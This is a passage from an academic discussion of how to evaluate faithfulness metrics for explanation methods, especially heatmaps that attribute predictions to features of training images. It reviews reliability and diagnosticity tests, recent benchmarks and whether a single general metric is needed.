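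Each type of damage tests a different property of the metric. Shuffling the scores within each training image tests whether the metric depends on where the highlights are. Exchanging the heatmaps of two test images tests whether it depends on the test input. Reversing every sign tests whether it distinguishes features that support a prediction from those that oppose it. For trivial changes, the tester could recompute the heatmap with new random noise in SmoothGrad, or alter the training pixels by a thousandth of their range. The training image has to stay the same throughout, because even a minor change can make a different image the most influential.

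A metric can be reliable without being valid, as Hedström and colleagues themselves warn. If a localization metric rewards highlights on the sheep, its score would hardly change after trivial edits and would fall after shuffling, but it would still give a low score to the correct heatmap, which highlights the red square.

To test validity, the tester needs pairs of explanations where one is known to be more faithful. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defines a metric's *diagnosticity* as

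diagnosticity = P(metric prefers u, given that u is more faithful than v)

A metric that scores explanations at random gets 0.5. The original version of the test used random feature scores as the unfaithful explanations, which makes it fairly easy. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, made it harder by editing facts that language models have learned. For example, they might edit one model to treat Berlin as the capital of France and another to treat London as the capital. Both models should answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital of France, but for different reasons. An explanation that mentions Berlin is faithful to the first model and unfaithful to the second.

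Zaman and Srivastava tested seven metrics for written explanations on two language models and four tasks. Each metric often did no better than chance. Graded metrics did better than pass-or-fail ones, which is a reason to avoid simple hit rates for training heatmaps too.

The same idea would work with planted squares. In one training set, every sheep photograph has a red square, and half the photographs of each animal have a blue one. A second training set swaps the colors. Networks trained on either set will probably label a sheep without squares as a cow, but the cause will be the missing red square for the first network and the missing blue square for the second. The tester can confirm this by adding squares to the test images.

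Some sheep photographs with both squares can appear in both training sets. A heatmap that highlights the red square in one of these photographs is right for the first network and wrong for the second. A metric that scores heatmaps by their appearance will rank the same one higher for both networks, so it will be right exactly half the time. This test needs only two trained networks for the explanations, plus any retraining the metric itself requires.

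### Recent proposals for a general metric

Several works from 2025 and 2026 aim at broader evaluation, but none provides a metric that meets these requirements. Zhang and colleagues make the most direct call for it, arguing that work on attribution to input features, training data and internal model components should share ideas. They identify three ways to evaluate all three kinds of attribution: comparing scores with the effects of actual changes, using the scores in a practical task, and asking people. They conclude that the field urgently needs more reliable and generalizable metrics. But they treat feature and data attribution as separate problems, so they don't specify what a score for a feature inside a training example should match.

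*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 publications and sorts their metrics into 41 groups. Its framework covers many types of explanation and lists desirable properties such as fidelity (technical correctness) and consistency. This helps in finding candidate metrics but doesn't validate them, and the review finds that there is still no consensus on which to use. It dates from January 2025, before Bacha and George published their method.

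*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* comes closest to a general formula. It defines each metric by three choices: which changed inputs to compare, how to assess the model's response to each, and how to combine the assessments. Eight existing metrics fit this form, including deletion-style metrics and faithfulness correlation. The feature-level datamodeling score almost fits, with masks as the comparisons and a rank correlation to combine them, but it retrains the model for each mask, which the formula doesn't allow.

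Benchmarks with known answers cover different parts of the problem. *XAI-Units* (2025) builds models whose correct feature attributions it can derive. It calculates them relative to a baseline input, so the replacement value is explicit, but it covers only the features of the input being explained. *Bergson* (2026), a software library for training data attribution, includes two tests that grade attributions to whole training examples. It computes the linear datamodeling score from hundreds of retraining runs. For models too large to retrain that often, it instead tests whether the attribution scores retrieve relevant documents.

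*DataDignity* (2026) uses fabricated documents to test whether methods can find the source of a language model's response. It cautions that a high rank is evidence that a document supports the response, not proof that the document caused it. This target is clearly stated, but support for a response is different from the effect of training. Both *DataDignity* and the benchmark of invented facts by Yu and colleagues grade documents rather than tokens.

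### One metric or several?

Looking for a single metric may be a mistake. Jiao and colleagues evaluate training data attribution on three practical tasks, and a developer who cares about one of them can use that result. *Navigating Disagreement* offers a theoretical reason for having several metrics. An explanation is faithful only if its claim is accurate, but a heatmap's claim is ambiguous. It could mean that the prediction depends on the highlighted features or that those features alone are enough to support it. The intended use has to determine which meaning applies.

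Even when explanations have a real use with legal requirements, more than one metric can still be acceptable, as consumer credit shows. American lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and those reasons must describe factors that the lender actually scored. This excludes some explanations, but the rules don't prescribe one method for choosing the reasons. The official guidance allows a lender to compare the applicant with people who barely passed or with all applicants. Suppose an applicant scores 10 for income and 12 for payment history. If people who barely passed average 14 and 20, the applicant's larger shortfall is in payment history. If all applicants average 22 and 21, the larger shortfall is in income.

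The uses of training-feature attribution differ at least as much, from paying data suppliers to cropping photographs, so this objection to a universal metric seems right.

Testing methods on separate tasks may not be enough. Zhang and colleagues note that such tests often fail to generalize to other settings. A method can also pass a test without explaining the model. Keyword search, for example, can find the documents that state a fact. If each group chooses its own task, readers can't compare the methods, and a developer with a new task has no evidence about which method will work on it.

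Most of the requirements don't depend on the task. Any heatmap should do better than a random shuffle of its own scores, by more than the variation between training runs. If it is meant to explain a particular prediction, it should also do better for that prediction than a heatmap made for another test image. Researchers could share these checks and add a separate accuracy metric for each target. Software for evaluating ordinary heatmaps and explanations based on whole training examples already works similarly, offering many metrics through a common interface.
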